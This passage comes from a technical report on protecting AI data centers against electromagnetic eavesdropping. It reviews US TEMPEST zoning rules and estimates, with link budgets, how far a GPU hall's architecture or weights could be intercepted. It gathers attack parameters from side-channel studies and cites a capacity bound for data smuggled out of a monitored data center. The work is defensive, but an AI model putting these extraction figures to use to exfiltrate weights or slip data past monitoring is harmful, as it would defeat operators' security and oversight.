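The two can be reconciled if the requirement is to contain the signals and the listed countermeasures are only ways of doing so. The coolant pipe fits this reading, because leaving out the nonconducting section does not help an eavesdropper. Other permitted reasons for omitting a countermeasure do not fit, because the signal is just as strong when the countermeasure would disrupt a unit's work or cost far too much. When a reviewer omits a countermeasure for such a reason, or a CTTA waives it, someone is accepting additional risk.

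In practice the statement seems to govern who may accept the risk. A commander may not accept a leak on their own authority, and only the officials named in the procedure may grant exceptions. An AI company would have no such officials above it, but it could still record the measures it does not need separately from those it needs but has chosen not to buy. Otherwise, someone reading the file later could mistake a budget decision for a technical finding.

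The instruction lists the six factors but not how much each one counts. This supports the Joint Security Commission's complaint, in *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, that the 1993 policy set no standard for judging a facility. One CTTA reviewing a GPU hall might emphasize how long it takes to steal a terabyte, while another reviewing the same hall might emphasize that the model weights repeat for months.

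The Air Force manual partly addresses this complaint. Two bases with the same grade of space and the same equipment start from the same list of countermeasures, and a central office checks the results. Reviewers still use judgment when they draw the inspectable space or omit a countermeasure, and other agencies do not have to follow the Air Force's tables.

The Commission's remedy was an annual national report on inconsistencies and costs, and the CTTAs' records could have supplied the data for it. Giving several CTTAs the same file and comparing their answers would be a more direct check. Some disagreement is probably unavoidable in a case-by-case system, since a standard strict enough to remove it would bring back much of the blanket protection that the 1993 policy replaced.

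### Changes since 2001

Federal rules still leave the decision to each agency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security* section, as of November 2024, directs agency heads to determine the need for TEMPEST countermeasures by weighing risks. They "may" apply countermeasures in accordance with the 1993 instruction, which the section still cites by its old name. An older Defense Department control, reproduced by STIG Viewer, lists fewer factors, omitting perishability and the equipment profile, but it presents the list as incomplete.

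The U.S. Air Force replaced much of its 2005 instruction in 2007 and amended the new version in 2009. The sequence of steps, the CTTA's qualifications and the statement about further risk all remained. The rules for repeat reviews became somewhat stricter. An office can now sign off on an unchanged review only once before it must prepare a new one, and moving equipment cancels temporary waivers as well as permanent ones.

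The Department of Energy reviews its headquarters more often. *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2024), a chapter of the headquarters security plan, requires a CTTA to review classified facilities every year and determine "what, if any" countermeasures they need. It also requires a review before the department buys computers for classified work, before it builds or alters a classified area, and whenever wireless equipment operates within 100 feet of such an area. Nobody may switch on a new transmitter in or near a classified facility until the CTTA has reviewed it and the responsible security official has accepted any remaining risk in writing. The department thus openly allows officials to accept some risk, which the Air Force manual appears to rule out.

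The Department of Energy's 2015 order also permits exemptions if a vulnerability assessment supports them. In July 2026, the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) gave the heads of field sites and designated security officials more freedom to make risk decisions. It does not cancel the 2015 order, so the CTTA's role in the department appears to remain.

In April 2012, the intelligence agencies removed references to "inspectable space" from the TEMPEST checklist at the request of an interagency advisory group, according to the revision history in ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs*. But version 1.4 of the checklist includes a question about the distance to the edge of the inspectable space, so reviewers evidently still use the idea.

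The Navy has made the most important change. According to Lynch and Heup, it used to decide on radio-frequency countermeasures separately for each project. In January 2023 it made them mandatory for all new Navy and Marine Corps SCIFs, and in February 2024 it extended the mandate to special access facilities in every location. Lynch and Heup attribute the change to growing vulnerabilities and to threats from new technology. A CTTA must still review every project and choose the most cost-effective measures, but no longer decides whether these facilities need radio-frequency protection.

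For these buildings, the Navy has partly returned to the blanket rules of the 1980s. A similar rule would be harder to justify for an AI campus, because a SCIF may be a single room, while a GPU hall can cover several acres and needs large openings for power and cooling.

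## Inspectable space and zones: turning controlled distance into a requirement

Much of a countermeasure review depends on two distances. The first is the farthest an eavesdropper could be from the equipment and still recover data. The second is the controlled distance, from the equipment to the nearest edge of the inspectable space. The 2001 U.S. Air Force manual shows how reviewers estimate both and what they must do when the controlled distance is too short.

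### What counts as inspectable space

An area can qualify as inspectable space in either of two ways: interception there is impractical, or someone has legal authority to stop it.

Inspectable space extends above and below the equipment as well as around it. A rack may be 200 meters from the fence but only 3 meters from another company's office on the floor below. Landowners also have little control over aircraft and drones overhead.

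Under the manual, reviewers judge what is "not practical" by imagining themselves as a spy manager. The manager has a technician who is trained in testing and analysis and has three to five years of experience. The technician has several receivers, an oscilloscope, a video monitor and some recorders, which together are expensive, though none is specially built. According to the manual, the manager is extremely unlikely to risk this person and equipment on a military base, but might do so if the information were vital and there were no other way to get it.

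The boundary is therefore where the risk of discovery becomes too high for a spy to accept, and it need not follow a fence. Reviewers may be able to include exposed places outside a base, such as an open field in full view of the guards, where a stranger with an antenna would stand out. An office inside the fence might not qualify if outsiders can work there unobserved.

This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, it is partly circular. According to the manual, a spy would have to come very close, and so take a large risk, because the site will have applied many countermeasures. But reviewers also use the boundary to decide which countermeasures the site needs. If a reviewer draws a generous boundary and omits countermeasures because of it, that may let a spy collect from farther away.

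The second is that the spy manager in the manual fears losing a trained person. A service that hides an unattended receiver and collects the recordings later risks only the receiver, and suitable radios have become much smaller and cheaper since 2001. Open ground deters that kind of collection only if someone searches it.

Legal authority is more clear-cut. The US government has it on every base in the United States and its territories, so all of that ground counts. On a base under foreign control, ground counts if US personnel can find or remove an interceptor together with the host nation's security forces. The host may still close some areas to them or require advance notice. The manual treats US personnel as having access to an area if the host requires less than an hour's notice, so the area counts, but an area that requires more notice doesn't count even if it is right next to the computer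 room.

The manual gives no reason for the one-hour limit. An hour is long enough for someone to switch off a receiver and drive away with it, so the rule is probably better for testing whether US personnel have real access than for catching anyone. A company could write the same limit into its contract for a campus in the Gulf.

Authority counts under the definition even if nobody uses it. A company that owned a square kilometer of desert could meet the condition without ever searching the land. The size of the inspectable space therefore doesn't measure how often anyone searches it. Reviewers consider guards and patrols separately, as part of physical control.

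### Mapping the boundary

The reviewer draws the boundary on a scale map. At a military base, the map must show every area where foreign nationals work alone, their nationality and purpose, and whether they can keep US personnel out for more than an hour. It must also show where other people from outside the US government work alone. The Air Force makes an exception for cleared contractors who process classified information and do a job that cleared government staff used to do.

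At a nonmilitary site, the map covers surrounding buildings out to 200 meters and identifies their significant occupants and activities. If the government occupies only part of the building, the map must also show who else is in it.

The inspectable space can have gaps inside the fence. On an AI campus, the electric utility might lock its own substation, and a telephone company might control the room where its cables arrive. If the campus operator couldn't enter one of these places within an hour, a reviewer who applied the foreign-base rule would leave it out of the inspectable space. If the substation were left out, for example, the controlled distance would run from the nearest rack to the substation wall, which might be much closer than the fence.

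One map can cover every system inside the same space. A campus with ten data halls would need one boundary and ten controlled distances.

### Facility zones and equipment zones

The manual sorts facilities into three zones by controlled distance. Zone A has less than 20 meters of inspectable space, Zone B has between 20 and 100 meters, and Zone C has more than 100 meters. The same bands appear in *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), the National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee (NSTISSC) document that the manual implements.

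Equipment also gets a zone letter, based on how far away successful interception is thought possible. That distance is up to 1 meter for Zone A equipment, 1 to 20 meters for Zone B and 20 to 100 meters for Zone C. Zones A, B and C correspond to Levels I, II and III of a classified laboratory test standard from 1992. TEMPEST-certified equipment meets Level I.

A Zone A facility has the least controlled space, while Zone A equipment leaks the least. Equipment suits a facility with the same letter or a later one. For example, someone might intercept signals from Zone B equipment from up to 20 meters away, and a Zone B facility has at least 20 meters of controlled ground.

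The manual's central table crosses the two ratings:

| Equipment | Facility Zone A (under 20 m) | Facility Zone B (20 to 100 m) | Facility Zone C (over 100 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A (interception possible to 1 m; Level I) | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Zone B (1 to 20 m; Level II) | Warning of serious hazards | No warning | No warning |
| Zone C (20 to 100 m; Level III), and all other red equipment | Warning of serious hazards | Warning of serious hazards | No warning |

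The three cells with warnings are those where signals could remain usable beyond the controlled distance. For these cells, the reviewer should have the CTTA compare actual test results for the equipment and the building, but the warning doesn't prohibit the installation.

Each cell has its own list of countermeasures, and every list begins with the minimum inspectable space, because distance is the main protection against radiated emanations. Most of the other items, such as separation between red and black equipment, shielded cables and separate power circuits, deal with conducted emanations, which distance weakens much less. The manual usually waives separation from a black metal line only if the line runs more than 1,000 or 2,000 meters (depending on the rule) from the building before it leaves the inspectable space. That is at least ten times the distance that puts a facility in Zone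 C.

Reviewers apply the rating of the leakiest device to the whole system. They use averages for similar equipment, or the "All Other RED Equipment" category, only if a device is missing from the government's list of zone assignments and has no test results.

The U.S. Air Force's averages put mainframes in Zone B, personal computers in Zone C and laptops in Zone D, but they have no entry for a rack of GPUs. A reviewer could treat the rack as a mainframe and put it in Zone B, or use the general entry for computers and put it in Zone C. At a site with 60 meters of controlled distance, the warning would apply under one of these ratings but not the other. Neither rating would be reliable, because the averages describe machines built before the manual came out in 2001.

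The Air Force manual's central table also has no row for Zone D, which NSTISSC uses for equipment that exceeds the Level III limits and which the manual elsewhere gives a range of more than 100 meters. The table puts untested equipment in the Zone C row, which assumes that its signals are always unusable beyond 100 meters. Nobody can know whether that is true of a GPU rack without testing it, so a site with 150 meters of controlled distance avoids the warning partly because of this assumption.

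A company that can't get more land can buy equipment with a better rating. TEMPEST-certified servers would move it to the top row, which has no warnings at any distance. Certified equipment is more expensive to buy and, according to the manual, costs about ten times as much to maintain as the ordinary version.

### Credit for floors and walls

Buildings also weaken signals, and the manual lets reviewers count this toward the facility zone. It assigns about 20 dB of attenuation to a floor or ceiling of concrete poured over a steel pan, which raises the facility by one zone in that direction. An 8-inch reinforced concrete wall provides about 12 dB, or three-quarters of a zone, and a cinder block or brick wall provides about 4 dB, or a quarter of a zone.

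These fractions are based on the manual's statement that the zones are 16 dB apart. The table has no entry for three-quarters of a zone, so reviewers presumably add the credits together. A reinforced concrete wall with a brick wall behind it would then provide 16 dB, or one full zone.

The zone distances don't support the 16 dB figure. In free space, the loss between a nearer distance d₁ and a farther distance d₂ is:

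loss in dB = 20 × log₁₀(d₂ / d₁)

This gives 26 dB between 1 and 20 meters, and 14 dB between 20 and 100 meters. The manual's separate rules for radio transmitters may explain the discrepancy, because they use 3 meters instead of 1 as the outer limit for Zone A equipment. The loss between 3 and 20 meters is 16.5 dB, so if the zones originally started from 3 meters, 16 dB would be about right for the first step and slightly high for the second.

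The error matters most at short range. The 20 dB from a poured floor has the same effect as multiplying the distance in open air by ten. A rack 1.5 meters above an uncontrolled room is therefore equivalent to one 15 meters away, which is still in Zone A, but the manual would raise it to Zone B. At 15 meters, the same floor gives the equivalent of 150 meters, which should be Zone C, but the manual would still allow only Zone B. The credit is thus too large below 2 meters and too small between 10 and 20 meters.

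The manual's figures for reinforced concrete are also inconsistent. It gives 20 dB for 6 inches but 12 dB for an 8-inch wall, which should block more. The steel pan could explain why a floor performs better than a wall, but the 20 dB figure is for concrete alone. Moisture, the spacing of the steel bars and the signal's frequency all affect the result, and the manual doesn't specify any of them. The 8 dB gap equals half a zone, so a cautious planner would use the 12 dB figure until someone had measured the wall.

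The credits apply only to radiated emanations. For conducted emanations, the reviewer looks for anything that weakens the signal on a conductor or keeps outsiders from reaching the conductor. If the whole building is inside the inspectable space, for instance, outsiders may have no access to its air ducts and water pipes.

### Measuring the building instead

Reviewers can have the building tested instead of relying on these rough credits. Under the method that NSTISSC describes, testers measure how much the structure weakens radio signals in four bands between 10 and 1,000 MHz. They compare the results with the loss between two antennas 20 meters apart in an open field, which in effect shows how much open ground the building is equivalent to. They can also rate parts of a building separately, so the operator can put the leakiest machines where the protection is best.

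The U.S. Air Force expected a team of three to need 1 to 1.5 days per building, plus travel. Testing a personal computer took another one or two days. Even if a data hall took several times as long, testing would cost very little compared with the GPUs. The manual also gives test results priority over all its other guidance, so a favorable measurement can override an unfavorable zone letter.

The European Union protects its classified information in a similar way. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Guidelines on Accreditation of EU TEMPEST Companies* (2019) lists two approaches. One combines facility zoning with equipment testing, and the other puts the system in a shielded enclosure. The zoning procedure is in a separate document. The Council drafts its TEMPEST documents to be compatible with NATO's, so the two organizations' methods should be similar.

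The United States and the Council of the European Union therefore both measure buildings. The main difference is that the US table also accepts a plain distance in place of a measured zone, while the Council doesn't list distance alone as an approach.

The US shortcut is useful because nobody can test a building that doesn't exist yet. A company comparing sites can measure distances on a map, choose the land, and then test the building once the walls are up but before the GPUs arrive. The test result would be more accurate than the map distances, but it could go out of date, because a new door, cooling vent or cable opening might let out signals that the original wall had blocked.

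### Uncertified servers at three distances

Suppose a company installs ordinary servers with no TEMPEST test results, so a reviewer has to treat them as "all other red equipment." The nearest uncontrolled ground might be 10, 60 or 150 meters away. The fourth column below shows how much more loss each site would need to match 100 meters of open air, the limit for Zone C equipment.

| Controlled distance | Facility zone | Warning | Extra loss needed | Required items on the list | With one poured concrete floor in the way |
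|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | A | Yes | 20 dB | 13 | Zone B; warning remains |
| 60 m | B | Yes | 4.4 dB | 13 | Zone C; no warning |
| 150 m | C | No | None | 10 | Zone C; no change |

With 10 meters of inspectable space, the company would have to keep the servers a meter away from black equipment, black wiring, power lines and any pipes that leave the space. It would have to shield all the red cables, even those that met every separation distance. The servers would need their own filtered power circuit. Rules also cover intercoms, music systems and televisions, which can pick up emanations and carry them out of the building.

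At 60 meters, the list no longer requires shielding for the cables of uncertified equipment, and the only office communications rule it keeps is the one for telephones. At 150 meters, the power filters and the separation from pipes become optional, and the required gap between red and black equipment falls to half a meter. Ten items still apply because the extra land does little to stop conducted signals. Many of these no longer apply if the outgoing lines are fiber and the power lines stay on controlled ground up to a large enough load. An AI campus with its own substation could probably arrange this.

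The central table calls the hazards "serious" at both 10 and 60 meters, but the detailed list for 60 meters omits the word, and NSTISSC doesn't use it for either distance. The calculated shortfalls are more informative. The site with 60 meters needs only another 4.4 dB, roughly what the manual allows for a brick wall. With such a wall, 60 meters is equivalent to about 95 meters of open air, and with an 8-inch concrete wall, to about 240 meters, using the manual's lower figure. A test of the building might well show whether it provides enough attenuation. The site with 10 meters needs the equivalent of ten times that distance, which an ordinary outside wall is unlikely to provide.

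A poured floor counts only if it lies between the servers and the eavesdropper. It doesn't weaken signals that leave through an outside wall toward a road, which are the more likely problem at 60 meters. At 10 meters, the uncontrolled space could easily be another company's premises two or three stories below, with at least two floors in between. If the credits for those floors add up, they would raise the facility from Zone A to Zone C in that direction and remove the warning. The servers could therefore be better protected from a tenant downstairs than from a car parked the same distance away.

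### What the scheme leaves unsettled for a GPU hall

The U.S. Air Force manual notes that most classified work takes place in offices, where it is hard to keep red and black equipment in separate areas. The problem is worse inside a GPU rack. A typical rack is about 60 centimeters wide, and its GPUs sit within centimeters of management cables, power connections and coolant pipes, so a separation of one meter is impossible. Even the reduced distance of 15 centimeters, which the manual allows if the operator isolates the black lines, would be difficult.

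The operator could instead treat the entire hall as red and apply the separation rules at its walls. This resembles the older arrangement that the manual describes as ideal, with one area for red equipment and another for black. A GPU hall may suit that arrangement better than an office, because fewer people work in it and its layout changes less often. The operator would still have to isolate or filter every metal line and pipe that crossed the walls and left the inspectable space.

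How to rate the hall is less clear. Equipment ratings apply to individual devices, but NSTISSC warns that a system can leak beyond its boundary even if every component passes the test. The cables between components, their shielding and each unit's grounding can create new emanations. A fair test would therefore need a group of working racks with their normal connections. Neither document gives a way to decide how many racks are enough.

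Running many racks together could make interception harder or easier. The manual recommends running several processors at once because the extra noise masks some of the signals, but it calls this "an aid but not a solution." If 1,000 similar racks ran unrelated jobs, they would emit 1,000 times as much power as one rack, or 30 dB more, and most of that would be noise to an eavesdropper trying to follow a single machine. If the racks processed the same values in step, some of their signals might instead reinforce one another. A single rack's rating isn't enough to determine which effect is larger, or how far away someone could intercept the hall's signals.

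The building test also has a gap, because it stops at 1,000 MHz. Modern GPUs have clock rates above that, and the links between them are faster still. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths, which pass more easily through small openings. A signal at 10 GHz has a wavelength of 3 centimeters, compared with 3 meters at 100 MHz. A hall with large cooling vents might therefore do well in all four test bands and still leak at the higher frequencies its equipment produces.

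In a large hall, unlike a small office, the operator could place the machines that hold readable weights or keys in the middle and use the outer rows for less sensitive work. If the outside wall is 60 meters from uncontrolled ground, a rack 50 meters inside the building has a controlled distance of 110 meters, which puts it in Zone C. Placing sensitive machines in the middle would be easier for a few servers that hold keys than for a large model whose weights are spread over most of the hall.

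Both documents offer shielding the whole facility as an alternative for systems so large that the usual countermeasures would be impossible or extremely expensive. NSTISSC recommends shielding only after a thorough comparison of costs, and neither document gives a size at which it becomes the better choice. A shield that met the Air Force standard of 50 dB would be equivalent to about three zones.

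The shield would also have to be a closed metal box, with filters or similar treatment wherever power, data or cooling passes through it. The operator would need to control at least 1 meter of space around it, or 3 meters in a high threat area. Staff would have to inspect it every year for rust, cracks and loose bolts, and retest it every three years.

The manual prohibits encryption equipment inside a shielded enclosure, a rule that is particularly hard to apply to AI hardware. It was presumably written for encryptors that are separate boxes between the red and black sides. Some GPUs now encrypt data themselves, so the red processor and the encryption device can be the same chip. A CTTA would have to decide whether the rule still made sense, since following it literally would keep those GPUs out of the enclosure meant to shield them.

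## How far signals from a GPU hall can be intercepted

No one appears to have published measurements of the emanations from a working GPU hall. Researchers have recorded single devices, mostly in laboratories and offices. An engineer can estimate how far a hall's signals might carry by using a link budget, which adds up everything that strengthens or weakens a signal between the chip and the eavesdropper. The estimated distance depends heavily on what the eavesdropper wants to recover. Researchers have recovered the design of a model from several meters away, but no published experiment appears to have recovered all the weights of a large language model from emanations at any distance.

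### The terms of a link budget

In open space, the power that reaches a receiver is:

Pᵣ = Pₛ + G − 20 log₁₀(4πd / λ) − L

Pᵣ is the received power and Pₛ is the power the device radiates in the signal of interest, both in decibels relative to one milliwatt (dBm). G is the receiving antenna's gain in decibels relative to an antenna that receives equally from all directions. The distance is d, the wavelength is λ, and L is the loss in walls and other obstacles.

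The receiver also has to cope with noise:

N = −174 + 10 log₁₀(B) + F

N is the noise power in dBm. B is the bandwidth in hertz, and F is the noise that the receiver's own electronics add, usually a few decibels. The figure of −174 is the thermal noise in one hertz of bandwidth at room temperature. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then:

SNR = Pᵣ − N + 10 log₁₀(n)

The last term is the gain from averaging n recordings of the same signal. At 0 dB, the signal and the noise are equally strong.

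Source strength is the least certain term, and it varies with the kind of information the signal carries. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found that a graphics card radiated much more strongly at its memory frequency than at its processor frequency. The memory signal rises and falls as the card reads and writes data, so it reveals the timing of the work. The researchers looked for individual weights in the weaker processor signal, which they thought more likely to carry the values themselves. A hall could therefore emit a strong signal that reveals the timing of its work and a much weaker one that might carry the weights.

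The distance term is reliable only beyond a minimum distance, which depends on the size of the radiating object. Horvath and colleagues put that minimum at about 1 centimeter, based on the size of the chip, but they concede that something other than the chip may be radiating. If the whole card is radiating, its length of about 30 centimeters raises the minimum to about 1.5 meters, farther than either distance they tested. In that case, predictions for 100 meters based on their results could be too high or too low.

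How much a wall weakens a signal depends on its openings as much as on its materials. By a formula from Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues, an unbroken copper sheet a tenth of a millimeter thick would weaken a 1 GHz signal by more than 400 dB. Real enclosures leak at seams, vents and cable entries. Some that meet an NSA specification achieve about 100 dB, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steel server cases and racks presumably weaken a GPU's signals too, but they need large openings for air, and the published experiments used consumer graphics cards and small development boards.

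The gain of a dish antenna is:

G = 10 log₁₀[η(πD / λ)²]

D is the diameter of the dish and η is its efficiency. At 2.5 GHz, a dish 1 meter across with an efficiency of 60 percent has a gain of about 26 dB. Doubling the diameter adds 6 dB.

A narrower bandwidth lets in less noise but also removes fast changes in the signal, which is one reason a model's architecture is easier to recover than its weights. A layer of a network can take milliseconds to run, so Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, could smooth 8 million samples a second down to 10,000. This can reduce random noise by up to 29 dB. The same smoothing would erase the effect of a single weight, because that effect lasts for a few clock cycles.

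Averaging improves the signal slowly. Each further 10 dB takes ten times as many recordings, and the eavesdropper has to align them all. In *Kraken*, alignment was harder because the timing varied slightly between recordings and the GPU changed its clock speed with its workload.

### What researchers have recovered

Most experiments have targeted a model's architecture, meaning the number, types and sizes of its layers. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, placed the receiver 2 meters from the GPU and then put a wall between them. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, tried to tell known networks apart on a small NVIDIA computer. The same group later targeted weights, most recently in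 *Kraken*.

| Experiment | Target | Distance | What the researchers recovered | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues (2021) | Several GPU models | A few millimeters from the power cable | Architecture | 1 |
| Liang and colleagues (2022) | RTX 2080 graphics card | 2 m, in the open and behind drywall | Types and sizes of the main layers | 1 for types, sometimes more for sizes |
| Horváth and colleagues (2024) | Jetson Nano, a small computer | Just above the chip | Which of 15 known architectures was running | 1 |
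| Xiao and colleagues (2026) | Five consumer graphics cards | Up to about 6 m | Architecture | 1, lasting 0.12 seconds on average |
| Horvath and colleagues (2026) | Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer | At the chip | All 288 weights in one layer of a two-layer network | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) |
| Horvath and colleagues (2026) | RTX 4090 graphics card | 25 cm | Evidence that the signal depends on a weight | 300,000 |
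| Horvath and colleagues (2026) | RTX 4090 graphics card | 100 cm, through glass | Rankings of likely values for single weights | 2 million |

One recording is enough to recover a model's architecture because each kind of layer uses power and memory in a characteristic pattern. Maia and colleagues found that this pattern depended on the kind of operation, not the numbers the GPU was computing. Liang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method cannot recover weights. A stronger signal of this type would show an eavesdropper the architecture more clearly but would not reveal the weights.

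Xiao and colleagues provide the best evidence on range. They trained a neural network to label each moment of a recording with the type of layer running. On one card, the labels were at least 86.7 percent accurate out to 5 meters but only 42.3 percent accurate at 7 meters. Moving from 5 to 7 meters weakens the signal by only 3 dB, so the method seems to work well until the signal gets close to the noise and then fail abruptly. This would also explain why a concrete wall lowered accuracy by only one percentage point in a separate test, since a strong signal can weaken somewhat and still be well above the noise.

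The 6-meter limit therefore reflects the antenna more than the GPU. In a preliminary test with a dish antenna, the attack worked from more than 10 meters. In open space, another 20 dB of antenna gain would extend the range from 6 meters to 60 if the GPU were alone.

A model's architecture is less valuable than its weights but still useful to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues used a model's architecture to build stand-in models and design images that fooled the original. Their success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with a mix of standard architectures. For a frontier language model, though, the layer sizes are probably a minor secret compared with the training methods and the weights.

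#### Detecting a weight and reading it

In the test at 25 centimeters, Horvath and colleagues ran a language model with about a billion weights. They kept one weight fixed in some runs, changed it at random in others, and found a statistical difference between the signals from the two sets of runs. This is a good way to check whether anything leaks, but an eavesdropper can't run this test on someone else's model. The researchers also filled each batch with copies of one input, while a commercial service batches requests from different customers together.

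The researchers tried to identify weights from 100 centimeters away. They assumed they already knew the seven neighboring weights in each calculation, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. In the three examples they give, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. These results are far better than chance, but only the first is an exact recovery. They conclude that exploiting the leak from this distance is "not yet practical".

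Horvath and colleagues estimate that without those seven neighbors, the search grows to as many as 2⁴⁴ combinations per weight, or about 18 trillion. For a model with a billion weights, that comes to nearly 2 × 10²² combinations, and a better antenna would not reduce the number. The estimate also assumes that part of the input stays fixed, which is hard to arrange because language models first convert words into preset lists of numbers.

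Bulk extraction of weights has succeeded only at very close range and on a tiny scale. The group's previous attack, BarraCUDA, recovered weights from an image network on an NVIDIA GPU, with results that the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes as highly accurate. *Kraken* cut the number of recordings needed from millions to hundreds of thousands. But the researchers chose the inputs, setting most to zero, and they recovered 288 weights, less than one three-billionth of the number in a trillion-weight model.

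Many developers take a public model and train a small set of additional weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would need only those additions. Partial extraction therefore threatens a colocation tenant with a customized open model more than a frontier developer whose weights are all secret.

Customers' data may leak more readily than weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering prompts and output from a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. A Raspberry Pi is a poor stand-in for a data center, where each GPU handles many requests at once.

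### An illustrative move from 1 meter to 100 meters

Suppose an eavesdropper can barely read a lone GPU's signal from 1 meter away. At 100 meters, the same signal is 40 dB weaker. If a wall weakens it by another 20 dB, the U.S. Air Force allowance for a poured concrete floor, the total loss is 60 dB, or a factor of a million. The eavesdropper can compensate with a better antenna, more recordings or both. The figures below assume a frequency of 2.5 GHz and that the antenna used at 1 meter has no gain.

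| Antenna at 100 m | Gain | Shortfall left | Recordings needed for every one at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 0 dB | 60 dB | 1,000,000 |
| 1-meter dish | 26 dB | 34 dB | About 2,400 |
| 3-meter dish | 36 dB | 24 dB | About 270 |
| 50-meter dish | 60 dB | None | 1 |

The last row is theoretical. A dish that size would be impossible to hide, and the gain formula doesn't hold for such a large dish at such short range.

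These numbers are not very reassuring for keeping a network's architecture secret. If a recording takes 0.12 seconds, 2,400 of them take about five minutes. An eavesdropper with a 1-meter dish could plausibly identify the layers of a network that a single GPU ran repeatedly, from 100 meters away and through a wall.

To rank the values of individual weights, however, Horvath and colleagues needed 2 million recordings at 1 meter. Multiplying by 2,400 gives about 5 billion recordings, which would take some 15 years at ten a second. Without the dish, it would take more than 6,000 years. The true figure with a dish would be higher than 15 years, because the researchers' antenna already had some gain. On the other hand, one set of recordings might serve for many weights, and a state could use better receivers and statistical methods than a university group. Even so, the margin is large, because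 a company normally replaces its models well within 15 years.

### An illustrative GPU among 10,000

In a real hall, the other GPUs also drown out the target. If 10,000 GPUs emit equally strong, unrelated signals from the same distance, the other 9,999 together are about 40 dB stronger than any one of them. The signal-to-noise ratio, now written as a ratio of powers instead of in decibels, becomes:

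SNR = S / (N + I)

S is the power received from the target, N is the receiver's noise, and I is the combined power of the other GPUs.

This reduces how much an antenna helps. If S equals N at 1 meter in the earlier example, then at 100 meters and behind the wall, the target is 60 dB below the receiver's noise. All the other GPUs together are 20 dB below it, so they make almost no difference. A 1-meter dish strengthens every GPU's signal by 26 dB, which raises the others above the receiver's noise and makes them the main obstacle. The ratio improves from −60 dB to only about −41 dB, and the eavesdropper needs about 12,000 recordings instead of the 2,400 that would be enough without the other GPUs.

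More gain can't raise the ratio above −40 dB if the antenna still takes in the whole hall. Removing the wall wouldn't help either, because the wall weakens signals from the target and its neighbors alike. A more sensitive receiver can compensate for distance, but not for masking by other equipment.

The limit assumes that the GPUs are equally far from the receiver and that their signals are unrelated, and either assumption may fail. If the target is 10 meters from the receiver and the others are about 100 meters away, the signal from each of the others is 20 dB weaker, and the masking falls from 40 dB to 20 dB. A receiver in the next cage of a shared building would have an even larger advantage.

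#### Directional antennas

A dish can also exclude signals from some of the other GPUs. At 2.5 GHz, a 1-meter dish has a beam about 8 degrees wide, which covers roughly 15 meters of a building 100 meters away. If the hall is 100 meters across and its GPUs are evenly spread, the beam covers about 15 percent of them and reduces the masking by 8 dB. The improvement could be smaller, because metal racks and walls would probably reflect signals from GPUs outside the beam into it. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs that share a model, but they leave this for future work.

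#### Synchronized training

During training, thousands of GPUs may perform the same step at almost the same moment. If their radio waves lined up perfectly, the combined signal from 10,000 GPUs would be 80 dB stronger than the signal from one, compared with 40 dB if the waves were not aligned. Perfect alignment is very unlikely because a wave at 2.5 GHz repeats every 0.4 nanoseconds and is 12 centimeters long, so the GPUs would have to match to a small fraction of both. Liang and colleagues note that graphics cards continually vary their memory clock to spread out interference, and separate cards would not normally vary it in step.

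The slower pattern of activity is much easier to synchronize. If all 10,000 GPUs compute for a while and then pause to exchange results, the whole hall's power use rises and falls, so neighboring GPUs reinforce the pattern instead of hiding it. An outsider might learn when a training run started, how long each step took and perhaps something about the model's layers. The values being computed would remain much better hidden, because GPUs in a training run usually work on different examples or different parts of the model.

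#### Repeated weights

A deployed model uses the same weights for every request, so an eavesdropper can average recordings made over weeks. Overcoming 40 dB of masking takes 10,000 times as many recordings, which is achievable if the signal repeats. But the inputs change with each request, and the experiments on weights relied on knowing the inputs. An eavesdropper could send known inputs to a public service, but wouldn't know which GPU handled each request or which other requests it was processing at the time.

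Training makes averaging harder because every step changes the weights slightly. Synchronized GPUs and fixed weights both make interception easier, but they tend to occur at different times. GPUs are most closely synchronized during training, while the weights are fixed when the GPUs are serving unrelated requests.

#### An upper limit on what could leak

Information theory gives a rough ceiling that doesn't depend on the method of attack. MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to study how much data a dishonest operator could smuggle out of a monitored data center:

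C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the largest possible number of bits per second, and the SNR is again a ratio of powers. At an SNR of −40 dB, a receiver with the 2 MHz bandwidth given in *Kraken* could obtain at most about 290 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take about a second to obtain and a terabyte would take almost 900 years. With 1 GHz of usable bandwidth, the limit rises to about 144,000 bits a second, at which a terabyte would take less than two years.

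Accidental leakage should fall far below this ceiling, because a GPU doesn't encode its weights for transmission and much of what it emits reflects inputs and timing. The wider figure is still a reason not to treat 40 dB alone as proof of safety, particularly as nobody has published a test of masking in a large group of GPUs. In the most comparable test, Xiao and colleagues placed a busy Wi-Fi access point 1 meter from the target. Accuracy fell from 97.1 to 88.4 percent and recovered almost completely when they moved the access point to 2 meters.

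An AI company could make the missing measurement itself by running a known job in the hall, recording signals at the boundary and checking them for any match with its own logs. Because the company knows what the GPUs were computing and when, it should be able to detect a weaker leak than an outsider could. Finding no match would be stronger evidence than any of the estimates above.

### Screens, consoles and key equipment

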